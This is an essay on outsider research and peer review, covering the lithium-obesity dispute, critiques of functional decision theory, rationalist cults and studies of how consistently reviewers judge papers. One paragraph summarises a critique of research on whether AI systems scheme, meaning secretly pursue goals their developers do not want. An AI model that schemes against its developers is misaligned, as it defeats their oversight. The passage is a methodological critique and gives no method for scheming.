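The Bank loosened its policy after Shinzo Abe became prime minister, and the book treats what followed as evidence that Yudkowsky had been right. A later LessWrong post, *Noting an error in Inadequate Equilibria*, disputes this. Japan's economy didn't do especially well in those years, and the new policy never became loose enough to produce the inflation its supporters wanted. Yudkowsky may still have been right about the old policy, but Japan never properly tested the alternative.

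The book's other main example is much smaller. Yudkowsky's wife had severe winter depression that a standard light box hadn't helped, so he filled their home with far more bright bulbs, and she improved. One person's recovery doesn't prove that the bulbs caused it, but anyone can try the idea without first persuading an institution such as a central bank.

Yudkowsky knew that people could abuse his argument. In a later chapter, *living in an inadequate world*, he imagines someone who dismisses physicists' views on the Higgs boson on the grounds that academia is broken, and he warns such readers that "you will detect inadequacy every time you go looking for it". This is a serious problem for the method, because nearly every institution has some bad incentives, and people who already disagree with the experts will be keen to find them.

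### Trespassing and doing one's own research

The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne thinks people should be more reluctant to judge matters outside their own competence. In *Epistemic Trespassing* (2019), he calls experts who do this "epistemic trespassers". One of his examples is Linus Pauling, a Nobel-winning chemist whose claims for vitamin C as a remedy went far beyond the medical evidence. Pauling's skill in chemistry may have made him more confident about medicine without making him better at it.

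Ballantyne thinks trespassing, or judging questions outside one's expertise, is widespread because so much research now crosses fields, and that recognising this should make people more modest. In Noahpinion's *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?*, Noah Smith reads him as telling everyone to stay in their lane, and asks who gets to define the lanes. Ballantyne's stated conclusion is milder, but Smith's question is a good one because a profession can claim a subject without knowing much about it.

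The crystallographer who solved a toxicology problem was also working outside their field, but did no harm. The firm could check the solution against criteria it had set in advance, so neither the firm nor the crystallographer had to guess whether the crystallographer was competent in toxicology. Pauling was more dangerous because the public had no such test and was likely to trust a famous scientist.

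Neil Levy, another philosopher, argues in *Do your own research!* (2022) that ordinary people who investigate expert subjects for themselves are likely to end up knowing less, because they may give up true beliefs for false ones or lose their justification for the true ones they keep. Accepting what experts say is a far more reliable way to reach the truth. Levy still sees a benefit in lay research, because it helps people understand a subject better. He recommends that they hold on to the expert view as they explore, and expect that they won't be able to confirm it or rule out its rivals.

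This is excellent advice for someone reading about vaccines in their spare time. It is less useful when experts disagree, as they did about Japanese monetary policy, or when a field has no settled view, as in much of AI alignment. It also can't be a rule for all researchers, since someone who always expects to fail to overturn the accepted view is unlikely to try.

### When an outsider is likely to do well

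Outsiders have the best chance of contributing when other people can check their results without having to trust them. Anyone could run nostalgebraist's code, and a proof assistant can check an amateur's proof as easily as a professor's. EleutherAI's members tested two ways of scoring language models on a widely used multiple-choice test. The recommended method scored a model on the letter of the right answer, such as "C". When they scored it on the text of the answer instead, its results improved about as much as they would have expected from a model 26 times the size. Other researchers could confirm this by running the test both ways.

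Outsiders also need access to whatever they want to study. Nostalgebraist could examine GPT-2's internals because OpenAI had released the model. GPT-3 was closed, so EleutherAI had to spend more than a year building large models. An outsider with an equally good idea about an unreleased model may have no way to test it.

There should also be a reason, other than difficulty, why professionals haven't already done the work. The field may be new, the work may be too slow for someone who needs a job, or a dominant figure may be discouraging others. The last reason would fit the evidence that outsiders move into some fields after a leading scientist dies. If hundreds of well-paid people have strong reasons to solve a problem and have failed, an outsider probably needs a method they don't know, as the crystallographer had.

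Relevant skills aren't enough. Levy and Varley argue in *Mind the guardrails* that trespassers must also know how and to whom to defer, by which they mean taking experts' opinions and the shape of existing debates very seriously. Trespassers can do this and still disagree with the experts. But a programmer with a new theory of why AI systems deceive people, for example, would need to be able to explain what researchers already think, why they think it, and which of their results the theory would have to account for.

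## How errors are caught, and how they persist, without referees

In 2021 the pseudonymous bloggers at Slime Mold Time Mold tried to explain why obesity has become so common, a question thousands of professionals were already studying. They blamed chemicals in the environment and suspected lithium most. Eleven months later a LessWrong user published a thorough rebuttal. The bloggers took more than three years to answer its main points.

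### The case for lithium

Slime Mold Time Mold (2021) made the argument in part seven of the series *A Chemical Hunger*. Psychiatrists prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder, and about half of patients who take it report serious weight gain, averaging 10 kg. Companies produced almost no lithium before 1950, but production rose steeply around 1980, roughly when the authors thought obesity had taken off. Some of the lithium ends up in rivers and tap water. Chile and Argentina, where some drinking water contains a great deal of lithium, were the most obese countries in South America.

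The difficulty was that patients take hundreds of milligrams of lithium a day, while the authors estimated that a person drinking ordinary fresh water gets 3 to 30 micrograms, or thousandths of a milligram. To argue that much smaller doses could matter, they relied on a small trial in which former drug users took 400 micrograms a day and reported better moods. They reasoned that if so little lithium could affect mood, it might also affect weight. The trial lasted only a few weeks, and they acknowledged that the researchers probably hadn't weighed anyone.

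They also had to explain why people who live higher up tend to be thinner, and they proposed that water picks up lithium on its way downhill. A study of American groundwater had instead found more lithium at high altitudes. They set it aside partly because it covered only 518 of the country's 3,141 counties. This was a fair criticism, but they were much less strict with evidence that supported their view, such as the weight of schoolchildren on one Greek island.

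LessWrong's readers liked the series. Eliezer Yudkowsky urged people in effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good, to fund the research. Its writers also appealed for money on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander's successor to Slate Star Codex. According to the copy of the appeal in Scene Wiki's *Slime Mold Time Mold*, they had raised $125,000 of the $650,000 they needed for their immediate projects. They promised to look into other contaminants if lithium turned out not to be the cause. The appeal directed donors to a non-profit called Whylome. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2022-H2 S-Process Recommendations* list $345,000 for Whylome from Jaan Tallinn, who also funds a great deal of alignment research.

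### Mendonça's rebuttal

By June 2022 the authors had reviewed what scientists knew about lithium in food. They concluded that most people probably ate at least 1 milligram a day, and that people might occasionally eat as much as a psychiatric patient takes. Natália Mendonça's *It's Probably Not Lithium* (2022), posted on LessWrong on 28 June, compared these claims with national surveys in which laboratories measure what is in ordinary food. The surveys found far less:

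| Place | Estimated lithium from food (micrograms a day) |
|---|---|
| Slime Mold Time Mold's estimate for most people | at least 1,000 |
| United Kingdom | 17 |
| Northern Italy | 18 to 30 |
| France | 11 to 48 |
| New Zealand | up to 31 |

France, New Zealand and Canada had tested 2,851 food samples for lithium, not counting table salt, and the highest concentration was 0.6 milligrams per kilogram. People eat about 2 kilograms of food a day, so someone who ate only the most lithium-rich item would get 1.2 milligrams. A low daily clinical dose is about 100 milligrams. The review had missed these surveys and relied mostly on old measurements by a single German researcher, which were much higher than almost everyone else's.

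Mendonça then checked whether lithium was reaching people in some other way. A Canadian survey had measured it in the blood of 5,752 people, and the median level was about 4,000 times lower than the minimum doctors consider effective. Even the 95th percentile was nearly 1,400 times lower than that minimum.

Large hidden doses should also have had other effects. In one study the blog had cited, 30 per cent of lithium patients had diabetes insipidus, a disorder unrelated to blood sugar that causes constant thirst. In the general population, about 1 person in 25,000 has it. If even 1 per cent of people were unknowingly taking clinical doses and reacted like those patients, there would be about 75 cases in every 25,000. Clinical doses also cause too little weight gain. From the trials and long-term studies she found, Mendonça put the average gain at between 0 and 6 kg, while the average American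 adult has gained about 12 kg since the early 1970s.

These figures make it very unlikely that people are eating clinical doses by accident. They are weaker evidence against the blog's other idea, that tiny amounts are enough if people take them every day, because nobody has run a long trial of tiny amounts. But comparisons between countries count against that idea. New Zealand and Canada have less lithium than Chile or the Canary Islands but more obesity, and the Vietnamese are very lean although they eat about as much lithium for their weight as Europeans do. These comparisons are not conclusive, since countries differ in many other ways, but the blog's own case used the same kind of comparison.

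Mendonça had better data on altitude than the study the authors had dismissed. The US Geological Survey's *Many Americans may be drinking groundwater with high levels of lithium* describes measurements compiled from 1,464 public and 1,676 household wells. Among the 1,027 household wells with published coordinates, lithium rose with altitude (correlation 0.46). The samples were untreated groundwater, not tap water, but this correlation made it hard to blame the earlier result on a shortage of counties.

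She also checked the blog's sources and found that its authors had misreported several. They wrote that the most obese part of Texas, near Louisiana, had the most lithium, apparently because they misread a map on which darker areas had less lithium. They put obesity among men in the West Bank at 50 per cent, but the source gave 49.1 per cent for urban women and 30.6 per cent for urban men. A reader had pointed out the Texas mistake in the blog's comments months earlier, but both claims are still in the post.

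Mendonça put the chance that lithium plays a major role in obesity at about 0.1 per cent. That looks overconfident for a question with so little direct evidence on small doses, but she made it easy for others to prove her wrong. She published her code and offered $300 to anyone who could convincingly explain away the food surveys. When she found she had left out which form of lithium a trial used, she corrected the post the same day and noted the correction at the end.

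### Three years to an answer

Mendonça had tried to reach the authors before she published. She left a comment linking to the food surveys, contacted them twice on Twitter and sent an email. More than a week later they had approved other people's comments but not hers.

A week after the rebuttal, the blog published a post about five of the studies she had cited, without mentioning her. To show that food can contain a lot of lithium, the blog cited a Brazilian measurement of 6.6 milligrams per kilogram in watercress. That figure was for dried watercress, while the surveys report food as people eat it. The Brazilian paper's figures imply about 0.175 milligrams per kilogram for the fresh plant.

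Slime Mold Time Mold's better argument concerned laboratory methods. Before a laboratory can measure the lithium in food, it has to break the food down, often with nitric acid. *How Much Lithium is in Your Twinkie?* (2023) reported that studies using nitric acid with a mass spectrometer, a common instrument, found only traces, while studies using other techniques often found more than 1 milligram per kilogram. Slime Mold Time Mold could find no study that had tried both approaches on the same food, and it was reasonable to want to test this. But Mendonça had already replied that some researchers using quite different instruments had also found very little lithium, so the choice of instrument can't explain all the low results.

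Slime Mold Time Mold could respond well to criticism that gave them something new to investigate. Their *lithium hypothesis of obesity recap* (2024) credits a Reddit user who objected that the Pima people of Arizona had become exceptionally obese long before the 1980s. They called this "an excellent point" and then argued that lithium in the local water explained the early obesity. This made the theory more interesting, but it also meant that a case that had looked like evidence against the theory now counted in its favour.

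Slime Mold Time Mold gave a direct answer only after someone better known pressed for one. In Astral Codex Ten's *Links For October 2025* (2025), Alexander wrote that he had been hoping for a response since 2022 and had finally got one by "pestering them on Twitter". He had given them a list of five criticisms. Slime Mold Time Mold's *Lithium Yay* (2025) replied that these were "generally confused" and misunderstood the argument. Mendonça soon answered again, and also questioned whether people's exposure to lithium had risen at all.

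One of the five criticisms was about timing. In *On not getting contaminated by the wrong obesity ideas*, Mendonça criticized the blog's wider theory of contamination, though she considered it plausible in principle. She argued that Americans had been getting heavier since about 1900, which doesn't suggest a chemical that arrived around 1980. The bloggers answered that the obesity rate did rise abruptly, by about 10 percentage points in the sixty years before the early 1960s and about 30 points afterwards.

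The obesity rate can speed up while average weight rises steadily, because a person counts as obese above a fixed line, a body mass index of 30. Suppose a population's index follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5, and the average rises in equal steps from 22 to 24, 26 and 28. The share of people above the line then goes from about 5 per cent to 12, 21 and 34. An abrupt rise in the obesity rate is therefore not good evidence of a new cause.

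Readers changed their minds much faster than the authors did. Several commenters said within days that Mendonça had persuaded them, and LessWrong's moderators curated her post. But the authors didn't have to correct their mistakes, and anyone who reached the 2021 post through a search engine would see the Texas claim with no warning.

### Checking a professor

The same kind of checking works on professionals. In 2017, Matthew Walker, a professor of neuroscience and psychology at the University of California, Berkeley, published the bestseller *Why We Sleep*. Two years later, Alexey Guzey, an independent researcher with no training in sleep science, posted *Matthew Walker's "Why We Sleep" Is Riddled with Scientific and Factual Errors* on his website. He concentrated on the first chapter so that nobody could accuse him of searching a long book for a few slips.

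Walker had written that routinely sleeping less than six or seven hours more than doubles the risk of cancer. Guzey found that the evidence didn't support this. Walker had also written that the World Health Organization had declared an epidemic of sleep loss, but Guzey could find no such declaration. Guzey later added what may be the most serious example. Walker had reproduced a bar chart from a study of young athletes, in which those who slept less had more injuries, but he had left out the bar for five hours of sleep, which broke the pattern. Athletes who slept five hours had fewer injuries than those who slept six.

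Walker replied to some of the criticisms in a blog post the following month. Many reviewers and readers had evidently trusted him because of his post at Berkeley. This wasn't a failure of peer review, since publishers don't usually send popular books to referees. Guzey needed no expertise to see that a bar was missing, because he only had to open the original study. Mendonça likewise only had to read the key on a map of Texas.

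He was very good at finding other people's mistakes but less convincing when he offered a theory of his own. In *Theses on Sleep* (2022) he argued that people need less sleep than experts recommend. A few months before she wrote about lithium, Mendonça replied on LessWrong with *Counter-theses on Sleep*, which argued that he had misjudged the research on sleep deprivation.

### A decision theory meets its referees

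Checking a claim against its source doesn't help much in philosophy, where the dispute is usually about whether an argument works. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at MIRI, set out a new account of rational choice in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017). It is easiest to see in Newcomb's problem, where a predictor that is right 99 per cent of the time offers someone two boxes. One is transparent and holds $1,000. The other is opaque, and the predictor has put $1 million in it only if it predicted that the person would take that box alone. Under causal decision theory, which many philosophers accept, the person should take both boxes, since the money is already in place and the choice can't change it. But people who take only the opaque box get $990,000 on average, and people who take both get $11,000. Under functional decision theory, a person should choose as if they were fixing the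 output of the reasoning they use, wherever that reasoning occurs. The predictor foresaw the choice by working through the same reasoning, so the person should take only the opaque box.

Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, refereed the paper for a journal. He recommended major revisions, but the editors rejected it because it had already been through one round. Referees rarely publish their objections, but Schwarz posted his on his blog, in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018). He thought the paper made a significant point but was unclear, neglected earlier work and didn't argue well enough for its conclusions.

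He also thought the theory was wrong. In one of his examples, a man deciding whether to have children knows that they would make him miserable. He believes his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory advised against having children, the man would probably not exist, and he prefers a miserable existence to none. The theory therefore tells him to have children, even though he already exists and will go on existing whatever he decides.

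William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher and co-founder of effective altruism, posted *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* on LessWrong in 2019. He imagined someone who must take one of two boxes, Left or Right. Taking Right costs $100. A predictor that errs once in a trillion trillion times has put a bomb in Left if it expected the person to take Right. The person can see the bomb in Left, and a note confirms that the predictor expected Right. Functional decision theory still recommends Left, because people who reason that way save $100 and almost never find a bomb. MacAskill thought it absurd to choose a painful death one can see coming.

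The theory depends on whether the predictor is running the same reasoning as the person, and he also argued that there is often no fact about which calculation a physical object is performing. Defenders replied in the comments that one should judge a way of deciding by how well people who use it do overall, and that taking Left is excellent by that standard. The two sides disagree about what makes a decision rational, which more comments were unlikely to settle.

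A version of the theory did get into a leading philosophy journal when the *Journal of Philosophy* published *Cheating Death in Damascus*, by Soares and the academic philosopher Ben Levinstein, in 2020. They introduced functional decision theory through counterexamples to its two main rivals, which philosophers already took seriously. They acknowledged that a full version would need an account of what would follow if a mathematical function had a different output from its actual one. Nobody has a generally accepted account, and without one the theory can't give definite advice in hard cases.

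Refereeing got the theory a careful reading from Schwarz, an expert who had no reason to be sympathetic. He expected an explanation that would satisfy someone who didn't already share the forum's way of thinking. But readers would have learned nothing from the journal's decision alone. Referees' reports are normally confidential, and readers could learn from Schwarz's only because he chose to publish it. Another journal, the *Journal of Philosophy*, published the theory with its central gap still open. It is quite normal in philosophy to publish an interesting theory with an important part missing, but a reader who took publication as a sign that the theory was sound would have been mistaken.

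### Why mistakes last

Schwarz had to learn an unfamiliar vocabulary before he could criticise the theory, and most experts won't take the trouble. Alignment researchers have coined many terms, such as "mesa-optimizer" for a trained model that itself searches for ways to achieve some goal. Researchers sometimes need a new word for a new idea, but a machine-learning professor who doesn't know the word won't find the posts that use it, and so can't tell the writers that someone has already tried the idea.

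Language-processing researchers make this complaint about mechanistic interpretability. One of its standard methods is activation patching, in which a researcher runs a model on one text, replaces some of its internal numbers with those from a run on another text, and sees how the output changes. If it changes a lot, that part of the model probably matters for the task. Jesse Vig and colleagues had used essentially this method in 2020 to study gender bias in language models, under the name "causal mediation analysis". In *Mechanistic?* (2024), Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe describe how two groups of researchers, one from language processing and one with roots in the alignment community, came to study similar questions with separate habits and histories.

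Reinvention can be useful, since a second group may improve a method or bring it to people who wouldn't otherwise have heard of it. It does the most harm when the first group had already found the method's flaws. Refereeing at a language-processing conference would have caught some of these cases, because referees often notice when a paper omits work from their own field. But some alignment researchers told David Krueger that they avoided such venues because they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to. As a result, the people most likely to recognise an old idea weren't among their readers.

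The people who do read one another's work often have other ties. Ahmed and colleagues, who study AI safety from outside and are sceptical of many of the field's claims, argue that building its community and producing knowledge reinforce each other. Researchers who do well go on to jobs at laboratories and policy organisations, where they spread the community's ideas. A critic may therefore be disagreeing with a friend, a future employer or someone who advises the critic's funder. Much the same is true of any small academic speciality, except that a university department also includes a few colleagues with no stake in whether AI is dangerous.

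Social ties helped both the lithium hypothesis and its correction. Yudkowsky recommended the research, Alexander's blog carried its appeal and Tallinn paid for some of it. Mendonça did all the work of the rebuttal, but the authors did not answer her messages, and it was Alexander who finally got them to reply.

Deference to founders is harder to measure. An endorsement from Yudkowsky can bring an idea readers and money before anyone has checked it, even in nutrition, where he had no special knowledge. Yet LessWrong's users contradict him in public. In the comments on Mendonça's post, he argued that overeating is more a symptom of obesity than its cause, comparing it to the way a growing tumour makes a patient eat more, and several people told him plainly that the comparison failed. Deference may be a more serious problem on questions that founders settled early, because newcomers learn the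 answers as background and don't think of them as claims to check.

*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, draws a warning from the history of ape language research. In the 1970s several psychologists taught chimpanzees signs and reported that they could combine them. For example, a chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water" and "bird" when she saw a swan. Herbert Terrace hoped to show the same with a chimpanzee called Nim, but after going through his own recordings he concluded that Nim was mostly copying his teachers' signs or responding to their prompts. Researchers who were fond of their animals had remembered the striking examples and neglected the many meaningless ones.

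Summerfield and colleagues see similar habits in research on whether AI systems scheme, that is, secretly pursue goals their developers don't want. They criticise studies that rely on striking anecdotes, lack a proper control condition or describe a model's behaviour in words such as "wants" without showing that the words apply. They also point out that many of the papers come from a small, overlapping set of authors who belong to a close community and already worry about dangerous AI. Their criticism is of the methods, and it doesn't rule out that AI systems scheme.

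The comparison gives little support to the case for refereeing, though. The first report on Washoe appeared in *Science*, and much of the later work also appeared in refereed publications. The referees were often psychologists with the same interests as the authors. It was Terrace who changed minds in the field, by re-examining evidence he had collected himself and had hoped would show the opposite.

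Such follow-up checks seem to be uncommon in alignment research. In a 2026 pilot study, Keivan Navaie of Lancaster University examined ten alignment papers and found that none cited independent verification. The sample was very small, and a new paper often can't cite a replication because nobody has had time to do one. Navaie also didn't examine forum posts, which might do better or worse. The result is a good reason to run a larger study, but it can't show how often anyone checks alignment research.

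### The defence from speed

Defenders of open forums reply that public comment is much faster than review. A referee usually takes weeks or months, and an author may wait a year for a decision, while a LessWrong post can attract serious objections in an afternoon. When readers found that nostalgebraist's plots of GPT-2 were misleading, new plots went up on the same page. Readers can also see the objection and judge the reply, and comments can keep arriving for years after a journal would have finished with the paper.

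Reader comments are a strong defence against error when an author cares about being right and the mistake is easy to see. They are weaker for claims that take weeks to check. Nobody had to examine the lithium hypothesis before people began to give money for it, and the detailed rebuttal came nearly a year later because one person happened to be interested enough to write it. Journals can be slower still, but an editor can require an author to answer a referee before publication, while a commenter can only ask, and the author of a privately owned blog can block the question.

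Readers on LessWrong can publish a criticism as a post of their own, and the original author can't stop them. This gives critics a real advantage, but votes and curation determine how many people see the criticism. A forum could attach a prominent notice to any post that a well-regarded rebuttal disputes, much as journals attach corrections to papers. This would take little effort and would help readers who arrive years later, though it wouldn't cover work hosted elsewhere.

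### When the mistake is about people

Some groups on the edges of the rationalist community have caused far more serious harm than a bad theory would. Ozy Brennan, a writer in the community, interviewed former members of several of these groups for *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* (2025), in the magazine Asterisk. The best known are the Zizians, a loose group of vegan anarchists whom reporters and police have linked to six violent deaths. Another group formed around a camp at the Burning Man festival, and women accused its leader of abuse. Brennan treats Leverage Research in the 2010s, before it turned to the history of science, as a less clear case. Its staff spent long hours examining one another's minds, and some were badly hurt by the experience.

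In Brennan's account, Yudkowsky's early essays attracted people who hoped to learn a better way of thinking and to help save the world. Most found friends and ordinary jobs. A few, often young and isolated, were disappointed that no such way of thinking existed and became easy recruits for anyone who claimed to have it. The groups that went wrong tended to cut themselves off, spend a lot of time on members' psychology, and believe that the fate of the world depended on them. Members might live with the people who employed them and probed their fears, so leaving could mean losing their home, income and every friend at once.

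These groups had no one outside to tell them that an idea was crazy. The same weakness lets mistaken arguments survive, but here the results were much worse. People who take arguments seriously can argue themselves into terrible conclusions one plausible step at a time. Most people stop when the conclusion is monstrous, even if they can't find the mistake, but someone who has learned to distrust that instinct needs friends who still trust it.

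The usual academic screening would probably have done little. Several of the Zizians had good degrees and had worked in technology, so a university might well have admitted them. Moderators judge writing, and someone who writes an acceptable first post can still be dangerous to live with. Event organisers could do more by checking references and sharing warnings about people who had harmed others, and some now ban people on such grounds. But warnings passed between friends can be unfair, and the accused may have no way to answer them.

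Ordinary workplace rules would have been more useful than an entry test. An employer shouldn't also be an employee's landlord or therapist, and staff need someone outside the group to complain to. Universities have such rules and still have abusive supervisors, whose students may keep quiet for fear of losing a reference. But a student who leaves a bad laboratory usually still has somewhere to live, unlike some of the people Brennan describes.

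## How well peer review sorts good work from bad

The lithium hypothesis attracted readers and money for eleven months before anyone published a detailed rebuttal. Whether a journal would have done better depends on how often editors and referees are wrong. Researchers have tried to find out, mostly by tracking what happened to rejected manuscripts or by giving the same paper to two committees.

### What became of rejected manuscripts

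Journals rarely let anyone study the papers they reject. Kyle Siler, Kirby Lee and Lisa Bero got access to such records for *Measuring the effectiveness of scientific gatekeeping* (2015), which followed 1,008 manuscripts submitted to the *Annals of Internal Medicine*, the *British Medical Journal* (BMJ) and *The Lancet* in 2003 and 2004. The journals accepted 62 and rejected 946. Phys.org's *Peer review could reject breakthrough manuscripts, study shows* (2014) reports that other journals later published 757 of the rejected manuscripts. Siler and his colleagues counted how often other researchers had cited each paper.

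The three journals chose well on average, in that the papers they accepted collected more citations than the ones they rejected. Among the rejected papers, those that had gone to referees were cited more than those that editors had rejected without review (desk rejection). Papers that referees had scored highly were also cited more than papers they had scored poorly. But the journals had rejected the 14 most cited papers in the sample, 12 of them by desk rejection.

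The rejection of all the top 14 papers is poor evidence that leading journals are prejudiced against outstanding work. The accepted papers made up only about 8 per cent of those eventually published. If the journals had chosen 62 of these at random, they would have expected to get about one of the top 14, and about a third of the time they would have got none. The result does suggest that editors who could tell a fairly good paper from a weak one weren't much better than chance at spotting an exceptional one. The 12 desk rejections are also less striking given that about three-quarters of all the rejected manuscripts were desk-rejected.

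Theodora Bloom, the BMJ's executive editor, replied to the study on the journal's blog in *Peer review and gatekeeping* (Bloom, 2014). She argues that people blame peer review for two different decisions. Referees assess whether researchers have done the work properly and whether the evidence supports the conclusions, while editors choose what will interest their readers. Bloom had an interest in defending her journal, but the distinction matters here because editors made most of the famous mistakes described in the study without asking a referee.

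Evidence from ecology on the average rejected paper is similar. *The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact* found that rejected manuscripts gained only 40 per cent as many citations as the median paper in the journals that eventually published them. The gap was smaller for manuscripts that dropped further down the journal rankings. The journals that rejected them had apparently noticed real weaknesses, although authors may also have kept submitting to journals slightly too selective for their work.

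Members of the US National Academy of Sciences could contribute their own papers to its *Proceedings* under looser review, while other people's papers went through ordinary refereeing. According to The Scientist, the researchers Rand and Pfeiffer compared more than 2,600 papers from 2004 and 2005 and found that the members' papers had fewer citations on average. But the most cited tenth of the members' papers had more citations than the most cited tenth of the others.

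Adam Mastroianni's view of science predicts this pattern, since looser review should let in more weak papers and more brilliant ones. But the scientists who used the looser review were some of the most eminent in America. They may have written more brilliant papers anyway, or attracted citations because of their names. The comparison can't show what would happen if a journal reviewed everyone's papers as loosely.

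### What citations leave out

All of these studies measure quality by citations, which have several faults. Researchers cite a paper because they used its method, because they disagree with it, or because everyone else in the field cites it. Physics Today's *Journal rejection doesn’t imply lack of article importance* (2014) points out that an excellent technical paper may have few possible readers. Bloom says the BMJ looks for research that could change how doctors treat patients. Citations miss much of that effect, because most doctors who change a prescription never write a paper about it.

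Acceptance can also cause citations. A paper in *The Lancet* has more readers than the same paper would have in an obscure journal, so part of the accepted papers' lead in citations may come from the journal's fame. Early citation counts can miss good work too, such as John James Waterston's theory of gases, which would have had almost no citations for more than forty years.

A few researchers have looked for signs of quality in the manuscripts. Brodeur, Carrell and colleagues (2023), in *Unpacking P-Hacking and Publication Bias*, studied the statistical results in papers submitted to a journal. By convention, many fields call a result significant if chance alone would produce one at least as strong less than 5 per cent of the time. When suspiciously many results only just meet such a threshold, some authors have probably kept trying different analyses until one met it.

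Brodeur and his co-authors found this bunching in the first versions that authors sent in, so referees who prefer significant results can't be the whole cause. The bunching was worse among papers that editors rejected at once than among those they sent to referees, so the editors were removing some of the most doubtful work. This is more direct evidence of useful filtering than citation counts, though it covers only one kind of fault.

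### Two committees, the same papers

NeurIPS is a leading conference in machine learning, a field where conference papers count for as much as journal articles. In 2014 its programme chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, split their reviewers at random into two committees and had both independently judge the same papers, about a tenth of the submissions. The 2021 chairs repeated the experiment with more papers. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports the results of the first experiment, and *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports those of the second.

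| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that both committees judged | 166 | 882 |
| Accepted by the first committee | 43 | 206 |
| Accepted by the second committee | 44 | 195 |
| Accepted by both | 22 | 99 |

When two NeurIPS committees reviewed the same papers in 2014 and 2021, each rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. In 2021 the second committee rejected 107 of the first committee's 206 choices (52 per cent), and the first rejected 96 of the second's 195 (49 per cent). The 2014 figures were 21 out of 43 and 22 out of 44. NeurIPS accepted 2,334 papers in 2021, so different reviewers might have rejected roughly 1,200 of them.

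Two committees choosing at random would have disagreed about 77 per cent of the accepted papers, so the reviewers did know something. Relative to chance, their rejections were no more consistent than their acceptances. A second committee would have accepted only 15 per cent of the papers that the first turned down, but a lottery would have accepted only 23 per cent, because the committees rejected most papers.

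The committees agreed least about which papers were best. In 2021, one committee chose 29 papers to highlight with a talk or a "spotlight" and the other chose 25, but only three papers were on both lists. A more selective conference would probably make more arbitrary choices.

Cortes and Lawrence used a statistical model to divide each reviewer's score into three parts: the reviewers' shared judgement of the paper's quality, the reviewer's general harshness or generosity, and the reviewer's personal opinion of that paper. After they adjusted for harshness or generosity, shared judgement and personal opinion each accounted for about half of the remaining variation in scores. Reviewers may agree about a paper's rigour and still disagree about whether its subject is interesting.

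The NeurIPS 2021 chairs showed some committee members what the other committee had decided. The members said the paper was borderline in 48 per cent of their answers, that their own committee was right in 45 per cent, and that the other committee was right in only 7 per cent. Most of this disagreement does little harm, since a conference has to draw the line somewhere. The disagreement was more worrying when one committee found an incorrect proof, a flawed method or a very similar earlier paper that the other had missed. Readers of an accepted paper can't tell whether its committee missed a problem like these.

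Both experiments have limits. The 2014 sample was small, and Cortes and Lawrence think the true share of accepted papers that a second committee would also accept lies between about 38 and 62 per cent. In 2021 some authors replied properly only to the reviewers who seemed to like their paper, which would have made the two committees more likely to disagree.

Agreement between two committees also doesn't show that either is right. Cortes and Lawrence observe that if both accepted the papers with the most references, their decisions would be perfectly consistent but worthless. They therefore checked how the 2014 papers had fared after seven years. Among the accepted papers, reviewers' scores had no detectable relation to citations. This is partly to be expected, because these papers had all scored well and their scores varied little. Among the 680 rejected papers they could trace, higher scores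 went with somewhat more citations (a correlation of 0.22). One rejected paper ended up with more citations than all but two of the papers at the conference. They concluded that the reviewers were good at recognising poor papers but bad at recognising good ones.

They also defend some of the inconsistency between committees. If every committee had the same prejudice against an unusual kind of paper, its author could never get it accepted, but when committees differ, the author has a real chance elsewhere. An outsider whose first paper is rejected by NeurIPS can learn from any mistake the reviewers found, but if the paper was near the borderline, the rejection itself is weak evidence of its quality.

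Nobody seems to have tested a forum's consistency by showing the same LessWrong essay to two separate groups of readers and comparing its karma. I expect the scores would differ a good deal, because the first few votes affect how many people see a post. For now, peer review's inconsistency is better documented than that of amateur forums, but it isn't necessarily greater.

### Who gets past the editor

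The largest recent dataset covers 110,303 manuscripts submitted to *Science* and *Science Advances* from 2015. LaBerge, Zhang and colleagues used it in *Manuscript Characteristics Associated With Editorial Review and Peer Review Outcomes* to examine which kinds of paper survived each stage. Editors rejected about 80 per cent of submissions to *Science* and more than 70 per cent of those to *Science Advances* without consulting referees, according to the University of Vermont, where Zhang works. The journals accepted 11.6 per cent of papers from the most prestigious institutions and 3.4 per cent from the least prestigious.

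The researchers traced most of this gap to the editors. The researchers could not judge the quality of the manuscripts, so the prestigious institutions may have sent better ones. However, authors from elite institutions were also rejected more often once their papers reached referees, as one would expect if editors had given them the benefit of the doubt. Editors and referees at these journals can see who wrote a paper, and Zhang would like them to try hiding the names. NeurIPS already does this, so an unknown author may get a fairer hearing there than at *Science*. Neither figure covers people with no institution.

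Referees look more useful in a study of their reports. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Demanding peer review is associated with higher impact in published science*, used a language model to analyse the correspondence between referees and authors for papers in *Nature Communications* from 2017 to 2024. Referees made most of their criticisms in the first round and focused more on a paper's main claims than on its presentation. Papers that faced tougher criticism later had more influence.

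The criticism may have improved the papers. Another possibility is that ambitious papers attract both hard questions and citations, which the study can't rule out because it includes only papers that the journal published. Even so, these results make it hard to believe that refereeing is a formality.

### After a leading scientist dies

Journal records don't include papers that researchers were afraid to write. The physicist Max Planck thought a new scientific truth wins mainly because its opponents eventually die. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) tested a version of this idea in the life sciences. It identified 452 eminent researchers who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active, at a median age of 61.

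The economists used a search algorithm to collect papers on topics closely similar to each paper that one of these scientists had led in the last five years of life. They treated each collection as a small subfield and compared the resulting 3,076 subfields with 31,142 others around similar papers by eminent scientists of about the same age who were still alive. Publication in both groups had followed the same course before the deaths, so a difference that appeared afterward was probably a result of them.

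The dead scientists' former collaborators published about 21 per cent fewer papers in these subfields than the comparison predicted, while people who had never worked with them published about 9 per cent more. Within five years the newcomers had made up for the whole decline. Their extra papers were also unusually good, at least by citations. The number of newcomers' papers in the top 1 per cent of the literature rose by about 38 per cent, while the number in the bottom quarter didn't rise. The newcomers worked on the subfield's usual problems but drew on different and more recent research.

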